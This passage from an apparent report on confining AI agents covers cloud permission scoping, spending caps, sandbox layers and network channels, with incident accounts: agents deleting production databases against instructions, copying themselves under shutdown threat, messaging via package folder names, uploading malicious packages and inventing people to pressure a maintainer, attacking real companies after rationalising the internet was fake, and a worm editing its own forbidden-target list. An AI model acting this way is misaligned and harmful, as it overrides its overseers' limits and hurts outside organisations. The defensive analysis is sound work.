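Evidence for a drive to persist is weaker. In the Kubernetes experiment, the shutdown threat led only one of four models, o4-mini, to start more instances, and that result comes from ten trials. Pan and colleagues saw an agent copy itself after it learned that people planned to shut it down, but this was an isolated case, and the setting made copying easy. In the second Kubernetes situation, the agents kept their service running because the prompt told them to.

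But an agent that doesn't care whether it survives can still do much of what a self-preserving agent would do. One of the first agents on the July board handed its notes to another that had the same task and more budget left, so the project continued without it. Others kept backups on the board in case their containers reset. The key material that agents left on OpenAI's server let a different model regain administrator access days later. No individual agent had been trying to last, but that made little difference to the people who had to clean up.

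The distinction matters more when an operator is choosing safeguards. If overreach is the problem, it helps to set tasks that can be completed, let the agent report failure without penalty and state clearly what is off limits. OpenAI's experiments suggest that instructions and a good harness can prevent a large share of overreach. These measures would not be reliable against an agent trying to keep itself running, because it could follow the rules until it had a chance to escape them. Limits on its credentials and network access would have to hold even if the agent was working against them.

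An operator who prepares only for agents that try to preserve themselves would watch for stolen weights and unexplained copies but overlook an agent that oversteps its access just to finish its task. As far as anyone has reported, no weights were copied in the July attack, so an alarm for copied weights would not have gone off. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A responder who finds an unexplained administrator account can't tell from the account why an agent created it, and has to remove it whatever the reason.

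## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

Cloud providers let customers limit a permission to one operation on one folder. An operator can make an unexplained administrator account much less likely by never giving the agent the right to create one. It is harder to know which permissions a job needs and to put the limits where the agent's own credential can't change them.

### How a provider decides a request

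Suppose an agent asks AWS to start a machine with GPUs. Once AWS has checked the credential, it works out which policies apply to the request, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. A policy can deny operations as well as allow them. By default AWS refuses every request except the root user's, and AWS (2025) describes the order of the checks for a request within one account:

1. AWS looks through all the applicable policies for an explicit denial. If it finds even one, it refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow.
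2. It checks the company's organisation-wide limits. Some cover what the identities in an account may do, and others cover what anyone may do to the account's resources. The request must be within both.
3. It checks for a policy on the resource itself, such as a storage bucket whose owner lets a certain role read it.
4. It checks the policies attached to the identity. For most resources, permission from either the resource or the identity is enough.
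5. If the identity has a "permissions boundary", an upper limit on what its policies can grant, the boundary must allow the request too.
6. If the agent is using a role temporarily and the session has a narrower policy of its own, that policy must also allow the request.

Only policies attached to resources and identities grant access, and other policies can only reduce it. For example, if a role's policy allows reading files, writing files and starting machines, and its permissions boundary allows reading, writing and deleting files, the role can only read and write files.

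An agent can sometimes get access that its permissions boundary doesn't grant, though. If a bucket's policy names the agent's current session directly, AWS lets the agent in even when neither the boundary nor the session policy mentions that bucket. An explicit denial would still keep the agent out, so an operator who wants to rule something out should deny it explicitly rather than just leave it off the list of what is allowed.

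Organisation-wide denials matter most for an agent with administrator rights. Such an agent can normally rewrite the policies inside its account, including its own permissions boundary, but it can't change a limit that the company's central account imposes. Barking Iguana's blog post *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* gives the example of a developer who has AdministratorAccess but can't create an access key because the organisation denies that operation. These limits cover identities in member accounts but not in the central account, so the central account is the worst place to run an agent.

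Google Cloud works in much the same way, under different names. It first checks whether a boundary makes the identity eligible to access the resource, then looks for denials, then for a policy that grants permission. If it can't evaluate a relevant boundary, it refuses the request. According to Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, a denial applies whatever roles the identity holds. An operator can attach a deny policy to a whole organisation, and every project inside inherits it.

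### What each restriction prevents

Giving the agent its own account protects everything in the company's other accounts, as long as those accounts don't grant the agent access. A new account also gives the agent little computing capacity for expansion. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* (European Sovereign Cloud edition) lists a starting quota of zero for GPU machines and five virtual processors for ordinary ones.

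Giving each run its own identity lets the operator see in the logs which run did what. It also lets the operator cancel one run's access without interrupting the others, which is impossible with a shared credential like the one OpenAI gave its agents.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a key that someone leaves exposed. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS deleted a production database hosted by Railway, a cloud company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting the storage volume was a reasonable step. It found a long-lived token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make clear which one to choose, and the easiest option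 created the broadest token.

If the token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. If it had covered only a test project, the deletion would have failed. Railway recovered the data, so the customer lost time but not its records. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions requested through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for those requests. Such a delay protects well against mistakes because nobody has to predict which deletion will be mistaken. It does little to prevent spread, since an unwanted machine is running and costing money as soon as it is launched.

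A broker holds the credential so that the agent never has it, receives the agent's requests, and carries out those that its rules allow. Project Navi, a small firm, has proposed one version to NIST, the US government's standards agency, in which the untrusted agent runs in one container, the broker runs in a second, and a third has the privileges and does the work. The agent can't leak the credential, and a copy of the agent on an outside machine would have no key to the account. But the agent can still get the broker to do anything its rules allow, so a broker that has administrator rights and approves every request effectively gives the agent administrator access. Abdelwahab describes Railway's own service for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, and concludes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set of tools does limit which operations an agent can perform,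 but the conclusion is too strong because the agent could still misuse those operations.

An agent that can make new credentials can escape these limits, so the operator has to withhold the rights to create users, keys and roles, to change policies, and to attach roles to machines, preferably through an organisation-wide denial. Attaching roles to machines is a risk because a machine's role may be more powerful than the agent's own.

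Limits on region and machine type stop an agent from renting GPUs that its job doesn't need, or from starting machines in regions that staff don't monitor. Listing the permitted types is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because providers keep adding new types.

For a few named actions, such as deleting stored data or starting a GPU machine, the operator can require a person's approval. The approval has to cover exactly what will run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design in which an approval is a credential that works once and only for the exact bytes of the approved command. The agent can't use it to run a modified command or to run the same command again later.

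### A nightly data job

A retailer might have an agent that starts at two every morning, reads the previous day's sales files, corrects formatting errors and writes a summary for the staff. Someone setting it up in a hurry would give it administrator rights, and the agent would be able to do its job.

Narrow permissions would let an agent that summarizes sales data read the sales folder, write to the summary folder and add entries to a log, using credentials that expire after an hour. A scheduler that the agent can't alter would start and stop its machine, so the agent would need no permission to start machines. Because the agent couldn't delete or overwrite the original sales files, somebody could run the job again the next day if the summary was wrong.

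| Kind of spread | With administrator rights | With the scoped grant |
|---|---|---|
| More machines or agents inside the account | Open, up to the quotas | Closed for new machines, though the agent could start a second instance of itself on its own machine until the scheduler stops it |
| Reach into connected accounts | Open wherever another account trusts this one | Closed, unless another account has given this role access |
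| A full copy on outside machines | The agent can change the network rules and send the files, but has to find a machine | The agent can't change the network rules, but permissions alone don't stop it from sending files wherever they let it |
| A copy of the agent's text files, using a rented model | As above, and the account may pay for the model | As above, but the account supplies no model and no new machine |

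The scoped grant mostly closes the first two routes. It does much less to close the other two, because sending a file to an outside computer doesn't require any cloud permission. The operator must also limit network traffic. The agent still has access to a day's sales data, which may itself be sensitive.

To write this grant instead of the administrator grant, somebody had to find out which folders the job uses, build the scheduler, and accept that the job will fail if the sales system starts saving files elsewhere. That is not much work for a job that does the same thing every night, but nobody can list in advance the folders that an agent investigating outages will need.

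### Putting a number on expansion

If the retailer sometimes has a backlog, it may want the agent to start extra machines. That permission makes expansion possible again, so it needs a quota. If the quota is eight GPUs and each copy of the model needs two, as with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model in Palisade's tests, at most four copies can run at once. At $5 to $8 an hour each, four copies would cost $480 to $768 a day.

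AWS explains that a request that would exceed the quota fails, so the cap works even if nobody notices a problem. But the normal job uses one copy for perhaps an hour a night, which costs $5 to $8, and four copies running all day would cost 96 times as much. A quota of two GPUs would reduce the worst case to $120 to $192 a day. The retailer would have to decide whether clearing a backlog faster is worth the higher possible cost.

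The limit of four also assumes that the agent doesn't switch models. The same quota would allow eight copies of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it wouldn't limit an agent that calls a hosted model.

AWS's quotas have further gaps. They count virtual processors instead of GPUs, so the operator has to look up how many virtual processors each type of machine has. They also apply separately in each region. If the account had the same quota in ten regions and no rule about where machines may run, the retailer's four copies could become forty. Some of Google Cloud's quotas are global, which avoids this problem. AWS also raises quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows, which can undo a limit the operator chose for safety. AWS reviews requests for larger increases, but the reviewer may have no way to tell that the operator didn't want one. An organisation-wide rule on regions and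 machine types is firmer, because it stays the same until somebody with central authority changes it.

### Why a billing alert is not a cap

A billing alert arrives after the money has been spent. AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can keep rising after the alert is sent. Four unwanted copies would cost between $240 and $384 in 12 hours, which most companies could absorb. But the LLMjacking victim who owed $30,000 after three hours could have run up that bill before the next update. An alert sent while everyone is asleep also goes unread until someone wakes up.

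Operators can attach an automatic response to a budget. AWS, for example, can apply a policy that stops an identity from creating more resources once spending reaches 80% of the budget. This response relies on the same delayed figures, though, and blocking new machines doesn't turn off the ones already running. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* describes a more drastic response, a small program that cuts off a project's billing when costs reach the budget. This shuts down every service in the project, including the free ones, and Google warns that spending may still exceed the budget. The retailer could tolerate the shutdown if the nightly job had its own project, but probably not if the online shop shared it.

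Google has since added something closer to a real cap. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that when a service's estimated costs pass a monthly amount, Google pauses new use of that service in that project. So far this covers four services, two for using AI models and two for running customers' code on demand. A cap doesn't pause machines that are already running, and these continue to cost money. The caps therefore help with hosted models, which a GPU quota doesn't cover, but an operator who is also worried about rented GPUs still needs a quota, which limits those well.

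The caps take effect after a delay, and Google charges customers for any usage in the meantime. They also lift automatically at the start of each month, so an agent that reached its limit on 20 November could spend again on 1 December. Anyone with the right billing permission can lift a cap sooner, so the agent must not have that permission. *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget*, a Tom's Hardware story shared on a forum by speckx (2026), describes how an attacker found a forgotten public key and sent 60,000 requests, passing a $1,400 spending cap as well as the $7 budget.

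### What broad grants have cost so far

The best-documented damage from agents with too much access is deleted data, not agents copying themselves. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a "code freeze", after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Accounts like this usually leave unclear whether the model was careless, the task was confusing, or the access was too broad, and each problem would need a different fix.

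In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of incidents by rebuilding them offline. For the Replit case, they made two versions of a software project that differed only in whether the automatic tests used the live database or a temporary one. They then asked current models to fix a bug. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 sessions where they used a temporary one. This kind of accident is therefore largely due to the database setup, which the operator controls.

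Researchers built 108 replications from 96 reported incidents and ran five current models on them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the hazard was present, and in at most 1% when it wasn't. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every test was based on a situation that had already gone wrong, but they are useful for comparing runs with and without the hazard. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

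In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent that had accessed government health portals. In a replication of the incident, the browser still had a saved sign-in for a restricted area. The five models used it in 14 of 15 sessions, and they never entered that area in the 30 control sessions. The Railway token had also been within the agent's reach by accident. Even after writing a narrow grant, an operator should therefore check what other credentials the agent could find, because agents seem quite ready to use them.

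Larger collections of reports show a similar pattern, though the causes are less certain. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses failures of coding assistants and rates the damage as high or critical in nearly 60% of them. In 48 incidents the user lost money, mainly because an agent had set up more resources than the work needed. These incidents are the closest match to unauthorised expansion in any of the collections, but nothing suggests that the agents were acquiring machines for their own purposes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving files. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets. Limiting the agent's permissions to the project's folder would have prevented much of this harm, although agents sometimes had a good reason to look outside it.

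These collections depend on what people chose to report, which favours dramatic cases. They can also mix real losses with demonstrations by researchers, so *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates the two in its 487 records. The details are often wrong too. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they checked and found two that the original sources contradicted. One headline reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

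### Can software write the narrow policy?

A provider can't apply a permissions policy until someone writes it, and with agents it is often unclear who should. The developer of ordinary software knows what the program does and can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent's user types a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. Agents therefore tend to have the same access to all their tools for every task, whether or not the task requires it. Researchers have tried several ways to automate writing the policy.

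Jing put a gate between the agent and the operating system. The agent describes what it wants to do in a fixed format, the gate decides whether to allow it, a separate program carries out allowed actions, and another keeps records. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the gate reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks in a sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, but often not the ones the benchmark had predicted. The overall improvement therefore looks solid, but predictions that the gate would stop a particular attack are much less reliable.

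The gate also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If each step of a 20-step job independently had that chance of being refused, about nine runs in ten would hit at least one wrongful refusal. A job that repeats the same steps every night should do much better, since the operator only has to fix each wrongful refusal once. An agent with varied work would keep running into new ones, and each would give its operator a reason to turn the gate off.

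Another approach is to train the model to use less access. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, defined how much authority was sufficient for each task and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to stay within that limit. On 400 further tasks, the training reduced cases of excess authority by about seven percentage points without making the model less capable. Operators can train an open-weight model this way, which is an advantage over renting a closed one. But seven points is a modest gain, and Tu and Tu say the training doesn't replace permission gates or sandboxes.

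*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) addresses one reason agents overreach. When a request fails for a temporary reason, such as a slow network, an agent may switch to a more powerful tool even though retrying would have worked. The paper proposes instructing agents to retry at the same level of privilege first, and training them to treat a more powerful tool as a last resort. An operator can add such instructions in a few minutes, and they seem worth adding, but they work only if the model follows them.

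*SkillScope* (2026) deals with "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. It tries to work out which of a skill's actions each task needs, then adds conditions so that each action runs only for the tasks that need it. For example, a skill might need to send an email when the user asks for a report by email, but not when the user asks for a chart. This is closer to what people mean by least privilege than a fixed list of permissions is, but it relies partly on a language model to judge what a task requires. If the agent has administrator rights, a wrong judgment could do serious damage. It is probably safer to let such systems narrow a set of permissions that is already acceptable, but never widen it.

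### Where narrow grants fall short

Some jobs need broad rights. An agent that moves a company from one cloud account to another has to read nearly everything in the old account and create nearly everything in the new one. An operator can grant these rights only for the days of the move and have a person watch the agent. This protects less than narrow permissions would, and even then a person should keep the right to manage identities.

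Permissions also accumulate. When a job fails because it lacks a permission, somebody adds it at once, but an unneeded permission causes no failure that would prompt anyone to remove it. AWS advises checking which permissions an identity uses. This helps with the clean-up, but the permissions for a job that runs once a year will look unused for most of the year.

Permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm when agents combine them. One agent might be able to read customer records but not contact the outside world, while another can send email but not read the records. If the first can pass text to the second, together they can email the records to anyone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining all of a company's agents together for such combinations before they run. This review can identify which combinations need a gate or narrower permissions, but someone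 still has to put those in place.

The same thing can happen with one agent and an ordinary program. If the retailer's website automatically publishes whatever appears in the summary folder, the nightly agent can edit the website, even though no policy lists that permission. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they left each other messages using their permission to store software packages. A provider evaluates one request at a time, and each of these requests is permitted.

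Human approval should catch some of this. In tests of defences by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm when the user had to confirm the action. Checks that looked for particular words in an action did worse, because a rephrased attack could get past them. Adding a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left it between 83% and 98%. Whoever approves an action would therefore probably find "this test will erase the live database" far more useful than "allow this command?"

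But people stop reading approval requests when there are too many. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approvals for each command because the interruptions slowed their work. Their machines had credentials for production databases, and two of their agents then deleted production tables. Both were scratch tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild, so nothing was lost and the company didn't treat it as a security incident. Nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. One anecdote can't show how often teams switch off approvals, but the developers' reasons were so ordinary that the practice is unlikely to be rare.

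An operator can therefore make approvals more useful by requiring fewer of them. The nightly job should need none on a normal night, so the person on call has a reason to read any request that does arrive.

### What governments advise

In the spring of 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. CISA (2026), which protects US civilian networks and infrastructure, lists privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks. According to TechInformed, the agencies warn organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise starting with low-risk tasks. Giving an agent an administrator credential for a company's main cloud account would contradict that advice. According to the law firm Reed Smith,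 the guidance also focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own tools, permissions and memory, so the agencies are at least aware of the problem of combined permissions.

NIST is working on the narrower question of how an agent should prove what it is and what it may do. In February it published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST is asking companies and agencies how they should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them. The draft received more than 600 formal responses. In November, one of its writers was still covering public feedback and next steps in a conference session,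 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). For now, operators have sensible general advice and the cloud providers' existing controls, but no finished NIST standard for agent identity.

### What a reviewer would check

A reviewer who has to decide whether a grant is safe can't do it from the policy document alone. The agent's real access also depends on resource policies, roles it can take on, and keys it can find. A useful review would include these checks:

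- **Refusals.** With the agent's own credential, in a test copy of the account, try to create a user, attach a stronger role and start a GPU machine in another region. All three should fail.
- **Who can change the limits.** The denials should be in policies that the agent can't edit, and the agent shouldn't run in the organisation's central account.
- **Stray credentials.** Search the agent's machine, its files and any signed-in browser for keys that belong to something else.
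- **The largest possible bill.** Multiply the quota by the price and by the hours until somebody could realistically respond, for every permitted region, then add calls to hosted models.
- **What happens to the output.** List every program that acts on what the agent writes, and every other agent it can send messages to.
- **The approval record.** If one person has approved 500 requests in a row within a few seconds each, the reviewer should assess the grant as though there were no approval step.
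- **An owner and an end date.** Somebody should have to renew the grant, and should have to explain any permission that the agent hasn't used.

The retailer's nightly job could probably pass after an afternoon's work, except on the question of where its machine can send data. An agent that repairs outages across several accounts probably wouldn't pass, however carefully someone wrote its policy. Its operator might do better to let the agent read widely and propose repairs, and have a person, or a separate identity with much narrower rights, carry them out.

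## What can a sandbox hold, and where does it fail?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. It might stop the retailer's nightly agent from sending the day's sales files to a stranger's computer, which narrow permissions can't do. The sandbox's isolation layer separates the agent's code from the machine it runs on, and its network rules limit where the agent's traffic may go. In the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026, agents reached outsiders through gaps in the network rules, so a stronger isolation layer alone would not have helped much.

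### Six layers of isolation

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program uses a "system call" to have the kernel open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An agent that exploits a serious kernel flaw can take over the machine, so the weaker sandbox layers differ mainly in how much of the kernel the agent's code can reach. This table lists the layers roughly from weakest to strongest.

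| Layer | What it isolates | What it costs | What its security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | One program from chosen files, system calls and connections | Very little speed | The host's kernel, which the program still uses |
| Container | A group of programs and their files from other containers | Little speed, some setup for each task | The same shared kernel |
| Container with an intercepting kernel layer | The host's kernel from the agent's system calls | Slower file and network work, and trouble with some programs | The intercepting layer and the restrictions around it |
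| Virtual machine | A whole operating system from the host's | Memory, start-up time and difficulty with GPUs | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |
| Separate hardware | The operator's other systems | The price of extra machines | The network rules between the machines |
| Physically disconnected network | Everything outside it | Somebody has to carry data and updates in and results out | The people who carry them, and nobody plugging in a cable |

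Process restrictions add little delay. *ActPlane* (2026) measured one such system with 32 active rules and found that it slowed a replay of an agent's recorded work by 1.9% and a much heavier programming job by 6.5%. Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, which takes 2 to 10 seconds a turn, so small delays elsewhere hardly matter. But the documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandboxing project, points out that a restricted program still makes calls to the same kernel that enforces the restrictions, so a serious enough flaw in that kernel would let the program bypass them.

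Containers have the same weakness. They give each group of programs its own view of the machine, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that untrusted code in a container can endanger the host machine's kernel. Containers work well for keeping ordinary programs from interfering with each other, but they are a poor choice for confining an agent that is good at finding software flaws.

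gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel handles the agent's system calls itself instead of passing them through. An attacker who breaks it is still inside another set of restrictions, so an escape usually takes several flaws in a row, according to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*. The price is slower file and network work, which gVisor's *Production guide* says is most noticeable for things like databases. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, measured 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new connection and 20 to 40% more overhead when reading files in sequence. A model's reply took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would not have noticed. The retailer's agent reads a lot of files, but it does so at two in the morning.

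A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. To reach the host, the agent has to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine, which has a much smaller attack surface than a full kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that AWS runs customers' code in stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. It also cautions that virtual machines are not obviously stronger than every kind of process restriction, because their relative strength depends on what the attacker can do.

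GPUs make open-weight agents harder to sandbox. Guan and colleagues explain that giving a virtual machine direct control of a GPU weakens the boundary around the machine, and that cloud providers avoid doing so for code they don't trust. An operator can avoid this by running the model server outside the sandbox and letting the agent exchange only text with it. The agent's commands then run on a machine with no GPU and no weights.

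*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses processor features to separate two virtual machines from each other and from the host. The agent runs in one, while the other holds the credentials, checks every file and network request, and keeps the log. These checks should keep working even if the agent takes over all of its own virtual machine. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, the design reduced file performance and increased the delay for short messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. Its guarantees also don't cover misuse of services that the operator has allowed, and much of the trouble in 2026 happened through such misuse.

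Putting the agent on entirely separate machines protects the operator's systems but not anyone else's. Running it on a disconnected network protects both. An open-weight model can run on such a network because the operator has the weights, whereas a closed model on its developer's servers can't. Publishing weights therefore makes the strongest form of isolation available to anyone with the hardware. An agent that manages a cloud account can't be isolated this way, though, because it needs an outside connection to reach the account.

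Abdollahi and colleagues report that capable agents have already escaped weak sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, through software flaws and careless settings. An operator should therefore assume that any one layer may fail and ask what barrier the agent would face next.

### Every allowed service is also a channel

The safest network rule blocks all outgoing traffic by default and allows only destinations the operator names. Blocking only known bad destinations would hardly work, because a copy could run on almost any machine on the internet. Operators usually name destinations by domain, which is easy to set up and would stop an agent from sending its files to a server whose domain isn't on the list.

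But one domain can serve millions of people, so an agent allowed to contact a code-hosting site for one library can also contact every other account on that site. An inspecting proxy can narrow this access. It sits between the agent and the internet and checks the content of each request, so the operator can allow downloads from one project and refuse uploads to any. *Sandlock* (2026) calls this level of control useful for agents and finds that the usual isolation tools don't provide it. However, a proxy has to decrypt traffic to inspect it, which gives it access to every secret that passes through and makes it a target.

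The AISI agents that exceeded their instructions in July did not need to break out of their virtual machines, because they had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

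A proxy that refused uploads would have prevented most of that. It would not close every channel, because even a request that only reads something contains text chosen by the agent. OpenAI found that in July agents wrote messages to each other in folder names on its package server. An operator can narrow a channel like this and control who is at the other end, but an agent that exchanges any information with the outside can probably pass a message.

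A cloud provider's programming interface is the most dangerous channel for an agent with administrator rights. Even if an operator blocks every other destination, the agent could start a new machine in the account with a single short request. That machine would be outside the sandbox and have whatever network access the account's rules allow, though the agent would not technically have escaped. To prevent this, the operator has to restrict the credential or apply network rules that the agent can't change to every machine in the account.

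### How long does a copy take to leave?

Network speeds are in bits and file sizes are in bytes, with eight bits to a byte. The 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's tests is therefore 952 gigabits. At 1 gigabit a second it takes 952 seconds to send, or about 16 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, which is a hundred times slower, it takes about 26 hours. The same sum for other things an agent might send gives these times, ignoring interruptions and overhead:

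| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's text files | About 50 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.04 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 14 days |

Limiting outgoing transfers to 10 megabits a second is good protection for a company guarding secret weights. The only copies are inside, so a thief has to move every gigabyte past the limit, and somebody has a whole day to notice the unusual transfer.

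With public weights, the outside machine can download the model from Hugging Face, as happened in some of Palisade's runs, and the operator's limit doesn't slow that download. Only the agent's text files must leave the sandbox, and perhaps the harness, though that is also public. To make sending 50 kilobytes take the same 26 hours, the operator would have to limit traffic to about 4 bits a second, or one letter every two seconds, which is too slow for any agent to do work.

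A limit on how fast data can leave the sandbox protects much less than a limit on where it can go, but it still has some uses. If the operator has retrained the model on private data, a rate limit slows the theft of the retrained version, though a copy of the agent could run on the public version instead. It also slows the theft of very large datasets, but ordinary business records are small enough to get out quickly. If the retailer's sales files for one day came to 200 megabytes, they would be gone in under three minutes.

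### A server that both sides trusted

The package server at the centre of OpenAI's July incident was partly a safety measure, so that containers didn't have to contact public software sites directly. The containers could reach the server, and the server could reach the internet, so an agent that took control of the server could use its connection.

Some of OpenAI's containers also had access to a web cache, a service that fetched internet pages under central rules. The agents that created a Hugging Face repository in May used the cache to get online. OpenAI had varied the rules by workload because some jobs needed a browser and others needed only packages. Each arrangement made sense for its job, but together they left several services that both the sandbox and the internet could reach, and each of these needed to be as secure as the sandbox itself.

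This kind of failure is hard to spot on a network diagram because no line connects the container directly to the internet. An operator has to follow every connection from the container and check what the service at the other end can reach. Credential brokers and inspecting proxies need the same check because they are shared services too.

### Tests that were online by mistake

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs checked.

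Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Each gave Claude a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a hidden piece of information from another machine. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but they didn't say which systems it could attack. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online without either company knowing.

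In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

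Mythos 5 caused the second incident by uploading a malicious software package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. To open an account there, it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, all of which failed, before finding a route that needed no payment. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It later convinced itself that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

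In the third incident, an internal research model also couldn't reach its intended target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic found all three cases within a day of starting the review and halted its hacking tests. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything, though the earliest attack dated from April. The arrangement did protect Anthropic, because the tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data.

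Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction saying that the models had not "escaped". A stronger virtual machine would therefore have made no difference. Somebody could have found the fault before the first run by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic says that it and Irregular should have done that kind of check, watched the runs live and read more of the transcripts.

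The first review had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. An early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in another of Irregular's exercises. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the supply chain for tests rather than to four separate models.

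That is only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September it withdrew that reading, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself usually kept attacking when they reran its transcript. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If the network rules are wrong, an operator can't count on the agent to notice and behave well.

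### Controls outside the agent's reach

The Toronto researchers, Guan and colleagues, had to confine a worm that was meant to take full control of the machines it ran on. They therefore assumed that the agent could disable any protection inside those machines, and put the controls in the host system underneath. The agent's behavior supported this assumption. As an extra precaution, the researchers had put a list of forbidden targets in the worm's own code, and the agent sometimes edited the list to remove a machine it wanted to attack. It also deleted a start-up check that was stopping its copies from running, but neither edit helped it reach the internet.

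The team's first control blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines except a few permitted kinds. The second was a proxy that made the internet seem available but served only copies of files that the researchers had saved beforehand. Unlike OpenAI's package server, this proxy had no live connection for agents to take over. The third control blocked outgoing traffic from the laboratory's servers, in case the proxy or another service failed. The fourth, the start-up check, was meant only to keep someone from accidentally launching the worm on an ordinary laptop. An automatic monitor checked the rules continuously, and every 60 seconds another program repaired one important network setting if something had disturbed it.

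The design also contained the worm when the researchers made a mistake. In one run, they accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords for the test network in with the worm's code. The agent found the passwords, shared them with its copies and spread very fast. But the passwords worked only on the test machines, not on the systems that confined those machines, so the mistake ruined only that experiment.

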